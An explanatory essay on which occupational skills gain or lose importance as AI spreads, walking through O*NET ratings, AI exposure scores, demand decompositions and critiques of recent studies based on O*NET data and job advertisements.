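# Which Occupational Skills Gain or Lose Importance as AI Spreads

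## What a skill profile is, and what complement and substitute mean

An occupation's skill requirements are what a person must be able to do to hold a job in it, such as write a report, read a balance sheet, calm an angry customer or repair a lift. They change as tools change. Since late 2022, when ChatGPT made generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) available to ordinary office workers, economists have studied which skills are gaining importance as AI spreads and which are losing it. Their studies disagree, most of all about social skills such as communication, teamwork and negotiation. Some find that employers ask for more of these skills as AI spreads, and others find that employers ask for less.

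Even if everyone agreed that client work now fills more of an accountant's week, we still wouldn't know whether accountants are better off. Software could have freed them to take on more clients, but the same change could also appear among those who remain at a firm that has let half its accountants go.

### One occupation's profile

A skill profile is the list of skills an occupation requires, with a measure of how much each one matters. The best-known profiles come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of more than 900 occupations, which covers all of them with the same 35 skills. O*NET gives budget analysts, who help organisations plan and check their spending, these ratings on twelve of the 35:

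| Skill | Importance (1–5) | Level (0–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Critical thinking | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Reading comprehension | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| Active listening | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| Speaking | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| Complex problem solving | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| Management of financial resources | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Writing | 3.13 | 3.88 |
| Social perceptiveness | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Negotiation | 2.63 | 2.75 |
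| Programming | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Installation | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Importance is how much a skill matters in the job, from "not important" at 1 to "extremely important" at 5. Level is how much proficiency the job needs. One skill can rank above another on importance but below it on level. For a budget analyst, speaking is more important than writing, but writing needs the higher level, perhaps because the job involves a lot of ordinary conversation and a smaller amount of writing that has to be good.

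People find the distinction hard, so O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*, a help page on the database's public website, explains it with lawyers and paralegals. Speaking is important in both occupations. On a scale stretched to run from 0 to 100, though, lawyers need a level of 70 and paralegals 54. Everyday examples fix the points on that scale: greeting tourists sits at 28, interviewing job applicants at 57, and arguing a case before the Supreme Court at 85. The stretching is simple arithmetic,

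$$S = \frac{O - L}{H - L} \times 100,$$

where $O$ is the original rating and $L$ and $H$ are the lowest and highest ratings possible. A budget analyst's 3.88 in mathematics therefore becomes 72 for importance and 55 for level, although the raw number is the same. Each skill also has its own examples on the level scale, so 55 in mathematics and 55 in writing are not equal amounts of anything.

All the averages fall on eighths of a point because eight trained analysts rate each occupation in whole numbers. *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Skills* (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2024) gives two reasons for using analysts instead of workers. Analysts understand the skill definitions better, and some workers may inflate their ratings to influence decisions on pay or training. The analysts agree closely, but the typical standard error of 0.16 still leaves a margin of about 0.3 either way, and one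 analyst changing one rating by one point moves the average by 0.125. A shift of a tenth or two between editions therefore means very little for any one occupation, though averaging over hundreds of occupations can make smaller shifts detectable.

Sources differ on what counts as a skill and which skills are social. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only general capacities that apply across many occupations, and sorts them into 17 categories built from O*NET data, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *A Look at New Skills Data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics*. Job advertisements list Excel and forklift licences alongside teamwork. Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs* classes negotiation, persuasion and instructing as social skills, but speaking, writing and active listening as "fundamental" skills. O*NET's *Data Dictionary*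 (2026) similarly lists speaking under "essential" skills and negotiation under "transferable" ones. An advertisement that asks for excellent communication skills covers skills from both groups. Two studies can therefore report opposite trends in social skills and both be right if only one of them counts speaking.

### AI exposure

Skill profiles contain no information about AI, so researchers link the two with an AI exposure score, a number for how far AI can do, or help with, what an occupation or skill involves. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's impact on work for the O*NET program and found that 16 used O*NET data. Most such studies first define AI, either by listing what it can do or by recording what people use it for. Several of them match conversations with Claude or Copilot to O*NET's task descriptions.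 The studies then score small pieces of work, such as single tasks or skills, and combine those scores into one for the occupation.

For example, O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists 14 tasks. Almost any rater today would give a high score to drafting contracts and summarising records, and a low one to calling witnesses to testify at a hearing. The combined score falls somewhere in between, and it would be the same whether law firms go on to employ fewer paralegals or to take more cases with the paralegals they have.

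This is the main limit of exposure scores. In their literature review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that better-paid occupations are more exposed across the various measures, but that it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers. The scores capture whether AI could do a task, but leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine whether and how fast people adopt it.

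Exposure data show which skills matter most in the jobs most exposed to AI at a given time. Across 873 occupations, Pew Research Center found that analytical skills such as science, mathematics and programming matter more in highly exposed jobs, such as robotics engineer, and mechanical skills matter more in jobs with little exposure, such as lift installer. Among workers in the most exposed jobs, 59% are in jobs where fundamental skills like critical thinking matter most, 26% in jobs where social skills do, and 2% in jobs where mechanical skills do. (The groups overlap.) Budget analysts, whose most important skills include mathematics and critical thinking, seem to fit the highly exposed group. But data from one point in time do not show whether mathematics is about to become more or less important in their work.

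### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers can follow change over time with three kinds of evidence. Official ratings such as O*NET's record what trained raters judge an occupation to need, and the program renews them in batches (157 occupations in the August 2026 release, according to O*NET's *What's New* (2026)). Job advertisements record the skills employers list when hiring, and they are plentiful and quick to collect. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus to Build Public Use Aggregate*, drew more than 10 billion data points from over 155 million online advertisements, partly because they found O*NET's updates infrequent and its samples small. The usual measure is the share of advertisements that name a skill. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found customer service skills in 37.1% of postings and administrative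 skills in 35.8%. However, advertisements cover only jobs open to new hires, and employers leave out skills they take for granted. Employer surveys record which skills managers say they look for or expect to need. They are the only one of the three sources that directly covers future needs, but managers face no penalty for guessing wrong.

### Total demand for a skill

All three describe what a job requires. To get from there to the total demand for a skill, one also needs to know how many such jobs exist. For a skill $s$, the total is

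$$D_s = \sum_o N_o \, r_{o,s},$$

where $N_o$ is the number of jobs in occupation $o$ and $r_{o,s}$ is the share of those jobs that require the skill. Between two dates, the total changes by

$$\Delta D_s = \sum_o \bar N_o \, \Delta r_{o,s} \; + \; \sum_o \bar r_{o,s} \, \Delta N_o .$$

The bars mark averages of the first and second dates, which makes the split exact. The first sum is the within-occupation change, which occurs when an occupation comes to require the skill more or less often. The second is the between-occupation change, which occurs when occupations that use the skill grow or shrink.

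An invented town has 100 budget analysts, half of whom need to negotiate, and 200 clerks, 10% of whom do, so 50 + 20 = 70 jobs require negotiation. Some years later there are 80 analysts, three quarters of whom need to negotiate, and 300 clerks, still at 10%, so 60 + 30 = 90 jobs require it. With headcounts and shares averaged over the two dates, the within-occupation part of the 20-job gain is 90 × 0.25 = 22.5, all from analysts. The between-occupation part is a loss of 20 × 0.625 = 12.5 among analysts and a gain of 100 × 0.10 = 10 among clerks, a net change of −2.5. Someone who read only the analysts' job advertisements would correctly report a steep rise in demand for negotiation but would not notice that the number of analysts had fallen by a fifth.

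If every occupation grows by 5%, the second sum grows too, even though no occupation has gained on another. Researchers who care only about the mix of occupations replace $N_o$ with each occupation's share of all jobs, which removes the effect of general growth. The formula also needs $r_{o,s}$, which O*NET doesn't provide because it rates how much a skill matters to an occupation and doesn't count the jobs that require it. Using the importance rating instead turns the sum into an index of how much the skill matters across the workforce. The index is useful for following trends, but it is no longer a number of jobs.

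### Complement and substitute

A skill is a complement to AI if demand for it, measured by employment and pay, rises because AI gets better or cheaper, and a substitute if demand falls for that reason. If firms hire more negotiators because the economy is booming, that isn't evidence of whether negotiation is a complement or a substitute.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give two everyday cases from older technology. Self-checkout machines do the cashier's job, so small improvements in the machines can push many cashiers out. Autopilot works alongside the pilot, and improving it makes the pilot more valuable. Economists measure where a technology lies between these poles with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when workers become 1% more expensive relative to machines. The growth models of the 1950s set this number at exactly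 one. With output given by $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, where $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour, workers always receive the fraction $1-\alpha$ of income, and no improvement in the technology $A$ can alter that. Later models let the elasticity differ from one. Above one, cheaper machines shrink the workers' share. Below one, they enlarge it.

A share of income does not determine the number of jobs, though, because employment also depends on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper. Even a tool that makes each worker more productive can reduce employment if the firm cannot sell the extra output.

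Employment and pay can also move in opposite directions. If AI takes over the easy part of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay can rise. If AI lets beginners do the expert part, more people qualify, and employment can grow while pay falls. The skill is then a complement to AI when measured by employment and a substitute when measured by pay, so it is better to report both results than to choose one label.

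### Four analysts and a drafting tool

In a hypothetical firm, four analysts each work 40 hours a week. Together they spend 80 hours drafting reports, 40 calculating and 40 talking to clients. The firm buys an AI tool that cuts the drafting to 20 hours and does not change the time spent on the other two tasks.

| | Drafting | Calculating | Client talk | Total hours | People | Client talk, share of work |
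|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 40 | 40 | 160 | 4 | 25% |
| With AI, same business | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 | 40% |
| With AI, double the business | 40 | 80 | 80 | 200 | 5 | 40% |

If the amount of business stays the same, 100 hours of work remain, enough for two and a half people, and client talk rises from a quarter of the work to 40%. If the cheaper service doubles the business, there are 200 hours of work, enough for five people, and client talk is again 40%. An analyst's week is divided the same way in both cases, and the firm's job advertisement for an analyst would probably be the same. Every analyst needs to be able to talk to clients, before and after, so $D_s$ for that skill falls from 4 to 2.5 in the first case and rises from 4 to 5 in the second. By headcount, client communication is substitutable in the first case and complementary in the second.

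Calculating has also risen from 25% to 40% of the work, although calculating itself has not changed. Shares of time have to add up to 100%, so when one task's share shrinks, the others grow. O*NET importance ratings and advertisement counts have no fixed total, so they need not move this way. But if raters or managers judge importance by how people spend their day, their judgments may well shift in the same way.

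For all four analysts to keep their jobs, the firm needs 1.6 times as much business, because the same service now takes 100 hours instead of 160. Suppose the tool costs almost nothing, wages stay the same, and the firm passes the whole saving on to its clients. The price then falls by 37.5%. If clients buy 60% more, they spend the same amount as before (0.625 × 1.6 = 1), and the firm still needs four analysts. If total spending rises, it needs more analysts, and if spending falls, it needs fewer. In the doubling case, spending rises by a quarter, so the firm needs five. The number of analysts therefore depends on how much more clients buy when the price falls, which a skill profile doesn't include.

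The cut in drafting time is steep. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the productivity gains in controlled experiments at 20–60%, though most of the experiments used simple tasks and all used models that newer ones have since surpassed. A 60% gain would reduce the 80 hours of drafting to 50. The firm would then need 3.25 people to handle the same amount of business, and client talk would rise to 31% of the work. This effect is smaller than with the steeper cut, but the same ambiguity remains.

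### What economists expected before generative AI

The question of which skills computers favour predates generative AI, and for about two decades it had a widely accepted answer. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set it out in 2003 in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. Computers then followed explicit rules, so they could replace people at routine tasks, which a programmer can spell out step by step, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. They complemented people at solving unfamiliar problems and at complex communication, where nobody could write the rules down. In US data from 1960 to 1998, computerisation was associated with less routine work and more analytical and interpersonal work. The model accounted for 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that came from changes within occupations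 whose names had stayed the same.

David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) extended the argument to social skills. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that require a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US workforce, while math-heavy jobs that require little social contact shrank by 3.3 points. Deming's explanation was that people who work well together can divide tasks by who is good at what and lose less time doing so. His measure of social skills averaged four O*NET ratings (coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness) and left out speaking and writing.

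This history applies only partly to AI. The 2003 argument assumed that machines needed explicit rules. Language models learn from examples, and writing a client report, the task that shrank in the four-analyst firm, would have been considered nonroutine and safe from automation in 2003. Deming's argument seems more likely to hold for AI because it is about people coordinating with each other. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite evidence that programmers who adopt AI spend less of their time on project management and coordination and more on technical work.

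## The official US occupation database, 2011–2025

O*NET's analysts have rated occupations on the same skills and scales for many years, so researchers can compare editions to see what changed. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, compared 2011 with 2025. They found that the capabilities most exposed to AI gained a little relative to others within the same occupation, while the occupations most exposed to AI came to require less capability overall. The two findings are compatible, but it is much less certain that AI caused either change, partly because O*NET's ratings are older than their edition dates suggest.

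### How old the ratings are

O\*NET's staff update some part of each of its roughly 900 profiles every year, according to O\*NET, using workers, occupational experts, trained analysts, job postings and machine learning. Job titles and software lists change most often, and skill ratings change much more slowly. Release 28.0, in August 2023, contained new skill and ability ratings for 90 occupations, according to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. Release 29.0, a year later, contained new ratings for 101, according to O\*NET's update log. At around 100 occupations a year, a full round takes about nine years. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) describes a five-year cycle, which would require updating nearly twice as many occupations each year.

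Each new edition repeats an occupation's old skill ratings until they are updated. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the 2023 and 2024 releases together updated the skill ratings of at most 191 occupations, about a fifth of the total. If the 2025 release updated another hundred, roughly two thirds of the profiles in the 2025 database still had skill ratings from before ChatGPT. For most occupations, comparing the 2011 and 2025 editions would then mean comparing two sets of ratings from before generative AI.

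The staff also redrew O*NET's list of occupations to match the government's 2018 classification of jobs, which federal agencies have to use, according to O*NET's *Supporting Statement A*. O*NET reports that in one release after the change, 53 of the 874 occupations with data had figures that the staff had combined from older occupations. A merged occupation's skills can appear to have changed when only its definition has changed.

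### Importance multiplied by level

Cantarella and colleagues follow about 120 items per occupation, which they call human capabilities. The items come from O*NET's lists of skills (such as writing), abilities (lasting traits such as stamina or deductive reasoning) and knowledge (subjects such as chemistry). For occupation $o$, capability $h$ and year $t$, they multiply the two O*NET ratings,

$$HC_{o,h,t} = \text{Level}_{o,h,t} \times \text{Importance}_{o,h,t},$$

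after putting both on a common scale.

Take the budget analysts of the previous section. With each rating written as a fraction of its scale, speaking scores 0.688 × 0.483 = 0.332 and writing 0.533 × 0.554 = 0.295, so the product puts speaking slightly ahead. Multiplying the ratings keeps a high level in a trivial skill from counting for much. The drawback is that a rise in the product does not reveal which rating rose. Between two dates,

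$$\Delta HC = \bar I \, \Delta L + \bar L \, \Delta I,$$

where $L$ is level, $I$ is importance and the bars mark averages of the two dates. A job can therefore score higher on writing because it needs better writing, because writing has become more central to it, or both.

The outcome is the 2025 product minus the 2011 product. If an occupation has no 2025 figure, they use the nearest earlier year, and if it has no 2011 figure, they use the nearest later one. They drop occupations last updated before 2013, because a job whose profile had not been updated would appear unchanged. They keep an occupation last updated in 2014, however, and use its 2014 ratings for 2025.

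They also drop any capability with a level of zero in either year, arguing that the job does not really use it. This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but it also removes cases where an occupation stopped needing a capability altogether, which matter a good deal for a study of whether jobs are narrowing.

### Two scores for exposure

The exposure score for each capability comes in two versions. One uses benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, such as solving competition mathematics problems or fixing bugs in real software. It covers all 383 benchmarks from the website LLM Stats. For each benchmark, it averages the companies' best scores in each year from 2023 to 2025, since the site has no earlier data.

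To connect the benchmarks to human capabilities, they used a language model that turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They used it to compare each benchmark's description with O*NET's definition of each capability, and linked each benchmark to the closest matches. A capability's exposure is the average score on the benchmarks linked to it. They multiplied this by the capability's importance in each occupation and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

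The other version is based on the number of items in AI Topics, an archive of AI news and research that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence maintains. For each capability, the authors wrote a search query from O*NET's definition plus synonyms, counted the matching items for each year from 2011 to 2025, and added up the counts over time. The search for active listening, for example, includes "dialogue systems", "meeting transcription" and "customer service bots". They scaled the totals from 0 to 1 and weighted them by importance, as before. This version covers the whole period, but it measures how much people write about AI in an area, which may differ greatly from how much they use it at work.

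Deductive reasoning is the most exposed capability by the benchmark score (0.69), followed by oral comprehension (0.43), speech recognition, active listening and reading comprehension (0.33). Reasoning and listening are therefore among the most exposed capabilities, although people often describe them as skills that AI will leave to humans. Strength, food production and, surprisingly, chemistry are the least exposed.

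Chemistry's position suggests that the matching is rough, since AI models answer chemistry questions well. Other matches are stranger. One of the closest overall links a test of everyday programming problems in Python and Java to speech recognition, which O*NET defines as understanding another person's speech. A translation test is matched to memorisation. The paper is right that similarity only decides which tests count towards a capability and does not inflate its score, but the score is still wrong if the wrong tests count. It's fair to say that AI has become good at much of what deductive reasoning involves, but the high score for listening is less reliable.

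The publication count produces a different ranking, with stamina first (0.60) and negotiation near the bottom (0.007). The paper interprets stamina's position as a sign of research on robots and physical automation. The search terms may also have raised its rank, because they include "sustained performance", a phrase that engineers use about machines. The correlation between the two scores is only 0.24 across individual capabilities in individual occupations, but 0.79 when the scores are averaged by occupation. Mathematicians rank first and textile pressers last on both lists.

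### A small gain within occupations

To see whether exposed capabilities changed differently from the rest, the authors estimate

$$\Delta HC_{o,h} = \beta X_{o,h} + \gamma_o + \varepsilon_{o,h},$$

where $X$ is exposure, $\gamma_o$ is a separate constant for each occupation and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The constant absorbs anything that happened to the occupation as a whole, so $\beta$ compares capabilities with others in the same job.

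The coefficient is positive, at about 0.020 with the benchmark score and 0.017 with the publication count. The estimates use 78,117 and 74,147 pairs of occupation and capability, respectively, but only about 120 different capabilities, with standard errors adjusted for this. The coefficients are larger for knowledge (0.061 and 0.040) and skills (0.037 and 0.032) than for abilities (0.019 and 0.017).

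A capability whose exposure is higher by 0.25 therefore gained about half a point on a 100-point scale over 14 years. That is a large gap, about twice the standard deviation of the benchmark score. For a budget analyst's writing, half a point would raise the product of importance and level from 0.295 to 0.300. If the level stayed the same, the importance rating would have to rise from 3.13 to about 3.17. If a single rater changed one rating by one point, the average would move three times as far. The shift is detectable only by averaging over hundreds of occupations.

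### A loss across occupations

The authors then add up the products within each occupation and test whether more exposed occupations gained or lost in total. This analysis covers 372 occupations, fewer than half of the 797 with exposure scores. It controls for the starting level of requirements, for workers' education, age, gender and race, and for industry. The coefficients are now negative, −0.14 with the benchmark score and −0.26 with the publication count, so an occupation with exposure 0.25 higher lost about 3.5 points by the first measure or 6.5 by the second.

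An invented example with two jobs and two capabilities shows how both results can be true. Reading comprehension is the more exposed capability, and the budget analyst's job is more exposed because reading matters more in it.

| Change in points, 2011–2025 | Reading comprehension | Manual dexterity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget analyst | −2 | −6 | −4 |
| Lift installer | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Reading lost less than dexterity in both jobs, by 4 points for the analyst and 2 for the installer, so the coefficient in the first equation is positive even though no capability gained in either job. The coefficient in the second equation is negative because the more exposed job lost more on average.

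The half-point "rise" is equally consistent with exposed capabilities rising and with their falling less than the rest, because the equation compares capabilities with one another. The paper's heatmap of average changes in four broad groups of occupations (cognitive, social and service, sales and office, manual) shows mostly declines, in all four groups. So at least some of the exposed capabilities probably held up while others fell.

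The paper interprets the loss as a narrowing, in which AI strengthens a few capabilities and the job sheds others. Its measure doesn't quite establish this, because adding up the products gives the total amount a job requires, not how many different things it requires. If every requirement of a job falls by a tenth, the total falls by a tenth but the range stays the same. Counting the capabilities above some threshold, or measuring how evenly a job draws on them, would test for narrowing more directly. Narrowing is still plausible, and researchers have also found narrower skill requirements in European job advertisements.

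Exposed occupations lost mostly abilities, the O*NET category that includes stamina, memorisation and deductive reasoning. For abilities alone, the coefficients are −0.12 and −0.13 and statistically significant. For the 35 skills, they are −0.077 and −0.039, with standard errors of 0.143 and 0.102, so the margin of error runs from a large fall to a sizeable rise. The study therefore does not establish whether exposed occupations came to require less skill in O*NET's sense of the word.

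### Communication, critical thinking and judgment

The authors also run a separate regression for each common capability and plot the results in two charts, one for each exposure score. They report positive estimates for many capabilities. The only zero or negative estimates they mention are for physical abilities, systems skills (the O*NET group that includes judgment and decision making), and some process skills (critical thinking, active learning and learning strategies). Speaking, writing and active listening are not among these exceptions, so communication appears to be gaining importance.

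The weak results for critical thinking and judgment are clearer with the publication count than with the benchmark score, as the authors acknowledge. They connect the pattern to Gerlich's research on cognitive offloading, the habit of letting a tool do one's thinking. But even if workers think less critically because they use AI, their jobs may still require as much critical thinking as before, or more if someone has to check the tool's output.

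These charts have a deeper problem. Critical thinking has a single exposure score, which is multiplied by its importance in each occupation. For any one capability, exposure therefore differs between occupations only because importance does. The regression for critical thinking in effect tests whether it grew more in jobs where it already mattered more, and AI plays no part in that test. Likewise, the two scores for a capability differ only by a constant factor, so the two charts should agree about its direction. They don't fully agree, which suggests that some other detail, perhaps the set of occupations behind each score, is affecting the results.

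The gain for communication and the lack of one for critical thinking both come from comparisons that contain little information about AI, so neither is reliable evidence of its effects.

### Could the result arise without AI?

Most of the period studied came before generative AI. The paper uses benchmark scores that begin in 2023 to explain changes that started in 2011, and the ratings often predate 2023 too. Cognitive capabilities were gaining on manual ones long before 2011, as Autor, Levy and Murnane found for the decades to 1998. The paper does not run the same regression on 2011–2019, which would be one way to separate the effect of AI from this older trend. If exposed capabilities gained just as much in those years, language models could not be the reason.

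Importance is also on both sides of the equation, as part of the outcome and as a weight in the exposure score. The authors reply that the outcome is a change and the exposure score is a level, so there is no reason to expect the shared weight to push the coefficient in a particular direction. They add that the constant for each occupation removes differences in average importance between occupations.

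This answers only part of the objection, because the outcome and the exposure score may both depend on the same importance rating. Suppose analysts raise the importance rating of writing for paralegals between the two dates. The outcome rises because importance is one of its factors. The exposure score also rises if it uses a recent importance rating, as seems likely for benchmarks that start in 2023. The two then move together whether or not AI had any effect, and the occupation's constant can't remove this link because it varies across capabilities within the same job.

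AI companies may build whatever employers are asking for, in which case demand for a skill would drive its exposure to AI, rather than exposure driving demand. To address this, an appendix replaces each capability's exposure with a prediction based on importance ratings from before AI. A capability counts as exposed if the occupations that relied on it are, taken as a whole, exposed. The coefficients grow to 0.042 and 0.033. Using older ratings also helps with the problem of having importance on both sides of the regression. However, the prediction mostly identifies capabilities that office and professional jobs use, so anything else that favoured those capabilities, such as better-educated workers or ordinary software, would also raise the coefficients.

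The paper's most telling check uses only the change in level as the outcome, leaving out importance. The benchmark coefficient then falls from about 0.020 to 0.008 and is significant only at the 10% threshold. The publication coefficient falls to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that AI mainly affects the capabilities that matter most in a job, so an outcome that ignores importance misses the effect.

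The simplest reading seems to be that exposed capabilities became slightly more important to jobs relative to other capabilities, with little sign that jobs need people to be better at them. This seems to fit better than the paper's main claim, that jobs now require higher proficiency in exposed capabilities, because if level barely moved, most of the gain must have come through importance.

Even a solid rise in a skill's rating would be hard to interpret, because no O*NET scale separates what the worker does from what the tool does. A paralegal who used to draft contracts and now corrects AI drafts may need more writing skill or less, and the rating would depend on how the rater thinks about the job. Cantarella and colleagues describe the ratings as answers from surveyed workers, but O*NET's analysts provide the skill ratings.

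The pattern also held in the authors' other checks, which based the benchmark score on the single best result in each year and the publication score on the growth in publications instead of the total. The coefficients within occupations stayed positive (0.016 and 0.068) and those across occupations stayed negative (−0.120 and −0.067). The pattern is therefore probably a real feature of the O*NET data, whatever its cause.

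The authors state that their indices are "not designed to capture the degree of complementarity or substitutability" and note that an occupation can gain jobs while its skill profile changes. The study uses employment only as a weight and wages only as a control, so it does not test whether demand for people with exposed skills rose or fell. In their conclusion, the authors nevertheless describe the capabilities that gained importance as complementary to AI. By the definition in the previous section, that claim would need evidence on employment and pay.

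### Other comparisons using O*NET

Frank and colleagues had already compared O*NET profiles over time, for 2010 to 2017, and they took the update cycle more seriously. They counted each occupation only in a year when O*NET had updated it, and compared that profile with the same occupation's profile in 2010. They stopped at 2017 because the new job classification would have made some occupations look changed merely through merging or splitting. This left 479 observations. Their measure of change is

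$$\Delta skill = 1 - \frac{\sum_s \min(a_s, b_s)}{\sum_s \max(a_s, b_s)},$$

where $a_s$ and $b_s$ are the importance of skill $s$ in the old and new profiles, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one skill goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and another stays at 0.7, the change is 1 − 1.2/1.3, or about 0.08. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 gives the same answer, so the measure captures how much a profile changed and not in which direction.

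Frank and colleagues then tested several published exposure scores against skill change. Skills changed more in occupations that experts rated as suitable for machine learning (a standardised coefficient of 0.39). They changed less in occupations with high AI exposure on the score by Felten, Raj and Seamans (−0.34), which is based on asking online workers to link AI applications to human abilities, although the two scores are supposed to measure much the same thing. Any single score explained little, but in the later, published version, Frank and colleagues (2025) found that all the scores together improved predictions of skill change by 61.1% over a baseline that used only year and occupation.

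Given this, it is somewhat reassuring that Cantarella and colleagues found the same signs with two very different exposure scores, although both scores use the same importance weights.

The loss of breadth does not necessarily contradict the economist Li's finding that jobs had been mixing more skills. A job that draws evenly on analysis, writing and negotiation is more mixed than one that needs a great deal of analysis and little else, even if the first job demands less skill in total. Jobs may also have mixed more skills for a time and then begun to narrow, which a comparison of only 2011 and 2025 cannot show.

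*The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) uses a single edition of O*NET to compare occupations rather than changes over time. It matches 744 occupations to exposure scores that Anthropic derives from how people use its model Claude, then calculates whether each of O*NET's 35 skills matters more in the more exposed occupations. Programming has the strongest positive correlation with exposure (0.46), followed by reading comprehension (0.37), writing (0.37) and active listening (0.34). Operating and controlling machinery has the most negative correlation (−0.46).

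These correlations show where skills are concentrated at one date. Jadhav and Danve list this as a limitation, although their title refers to a shift. Writing was presumably important in office jobs in 2011 too, before anyone used Claude there. Repeating the calculation on an older edition of O*NET would show whether the link between writing and exposed jobs has grown stronger or weaker.

They also tested four language models on 263 written tasks covering all 35 skills. The models scored highest on mathematics (73 out of 100) and programming (72), and lowest on reading comprehension (46) and active listening (42). Reading and listening are among the most exposed capabilities in Cantarella and colleagues' benchmark score, so the two studies disagree about what AI can do.

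Neither ranking is very reliable on this point, and the low scores are the less reliable evidence. Jadhav and Danve's scoring program rewarded long, well-structured answers without checking whether they were correct. As a result, the models scored higher on hard tasks (61) than on easy ones (53), which the two researchers call an artefact. They argue that AI is weakest at the skills that exposed jobs need most, but the correlation across the 35 skills is −0.20, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

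They also report that 78.7% of the interactions in Anthropic's data are augmentation, in which a person works with Claude step by step or learns from it rather than handing over a whole task. This percentage describes how conversations go, and it doesn't measure how many workers a firm needs. Every analyst in the previous section's four-analyst firm might use the drafting tool this way, and the firm could still end up needing fewer of them.

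In *Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?*, Anthropic's Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) classified which of O*NET's 35 skills appeared in Claude's replies. Critical thinking appeared most often, and installation and equipment maintenance were rare. Active listening came second, probably because Claude tends to rephrase requests and ask clarifying questions whatever the topic, so its high rank doesn't mean that users were seeking that skill.

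## Job advertisements in the United States, Britain and Australia, 2018–2024

O*NET's ratings of an occupation can be years old, but employers write a new advertisement whenever they hire, so changes in skill requirements should appear sooner in advertisements. The best-known case that AI raises demand for human skills is *Complement or substitute?* (2024), in which Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues analysed nearly 30 million advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They conclude that AI shifts demand towards skills such as analytical thinking and resilience, even in jobs that do not involve AI. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because much of it concerns the wording of advertisements for AI specialists and the rest compares different companies with one another.

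Mäkelä and colleagues first posted the paper in December 2024 and last revised it in June 2026. Mäkelä and Stephany (2025) issued a version under the same title in February 2025, based on about 12 million US advertisements. Many readers know the paper for that version's claim that AI's complementary effects are up to 1.7 times as large as its substitution effects. The claim no longer appears in the abstract.

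### What makes an advertisement an AI role

The advertisements come from Lightcast, a company that collects them from more than 65,000 websites and converts the text of each into a list of skills. The main comparison is between AI roles and other roles in about 10 million US advertisements.

The researchers identify an AI role by the skills in the advertisement, so a human resources manager at an AI company doesn't count unless the job itself requires AI. In the February 2025 version, one AI skill from a list of 115 is enough. The list includes deep learning, TensorFlow (a software library for building AI models) and ChatGPT, and the researchers divide it into skills for creating AI and skills for using it. Even the skills for using AI include principal component analysis and support vector machines, statistical methods little known outside data work, so most AI roles are probably jobs for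 data scientists and engineers.

In that version, 47,871 of 11,729,662 advertisements (0.4%) were for AI roles. An advertisement for a paralegal who drafts contracts with a chatbot all day would not be counted unless it mentioned the chatbot. The study in effect measures employers' demand for AI specialists, which is only loosely related to how much their staff use AI. Mentions of AI have also become more common since. According to Indeed figures reported by The Decoder, an AI news site, 9.4% of British advertisements mentioned AI or related tools by late June 2026, up from about 2% in 2023.

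### Skills sorted in advance

Mäkelä and colleagues used earlier research to sort skills into seven "complementary" groups and four "substitutable" ones before they examined the advertisements. The February 2025 version of their paper lists the skills in the seven complementary groups at that stage and compares how often advertisements for data scientists mention them.

| Complementary group | Number of skills | Examples | Odds of a mention in data scientist advertisements |
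|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinking | 6 | Problem solving, critical thinking | 89% higher |
| Technical proficiency | 4 | Technical acumen, information technology | 41% higher |
| Resilience and agility | 19 | Adaptability, willingness to learn | 36% higher |
| Digital literacy | 8 | Computer literacy, computer keyboards | 18% higher |
| Self-efficiency | 10 | Self-motivation, strong work ethic | 13% higher |
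| Working with others | 22 | Teamwork, social perceptiveness | 7% higher |
| Ethics | 2 | Business ethics | 44% lower |

The substitutable groups in that version covered customer service, clerical and financial administration, writing reports and memos, editing text, and simple data work such as filing.

Sorting skills into groups in advance stops researchers from choosing which ones count as complementary after seeing the results. But it also means that "complementary" skills are those that earlier researchers expected to go well with AI. If these skills are common in AI roles, the expectation about AI roles was right, but this doesn't show whether better or cheaper AI makes employers want more people who have them. Some of the groups also nearly describe the job itself. An employer hiring someone to build statistical models will ask for analytical skills, as it would have in 1995.

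The evidence that AI roles avoid substitutable skills would also have been weaker if the main results had included two more groups of skills. An appendix to the February 2025 version lists information management (which includes research) and prediction and decision-making as groups of substitutable skills, but the 18 substitutable skills behind the main results leave both out. Advertisements in every category of AI role mentioned these two groups more often than other advertisements did, which Mäkelä and Stephany describe as a gap between theory and practice.

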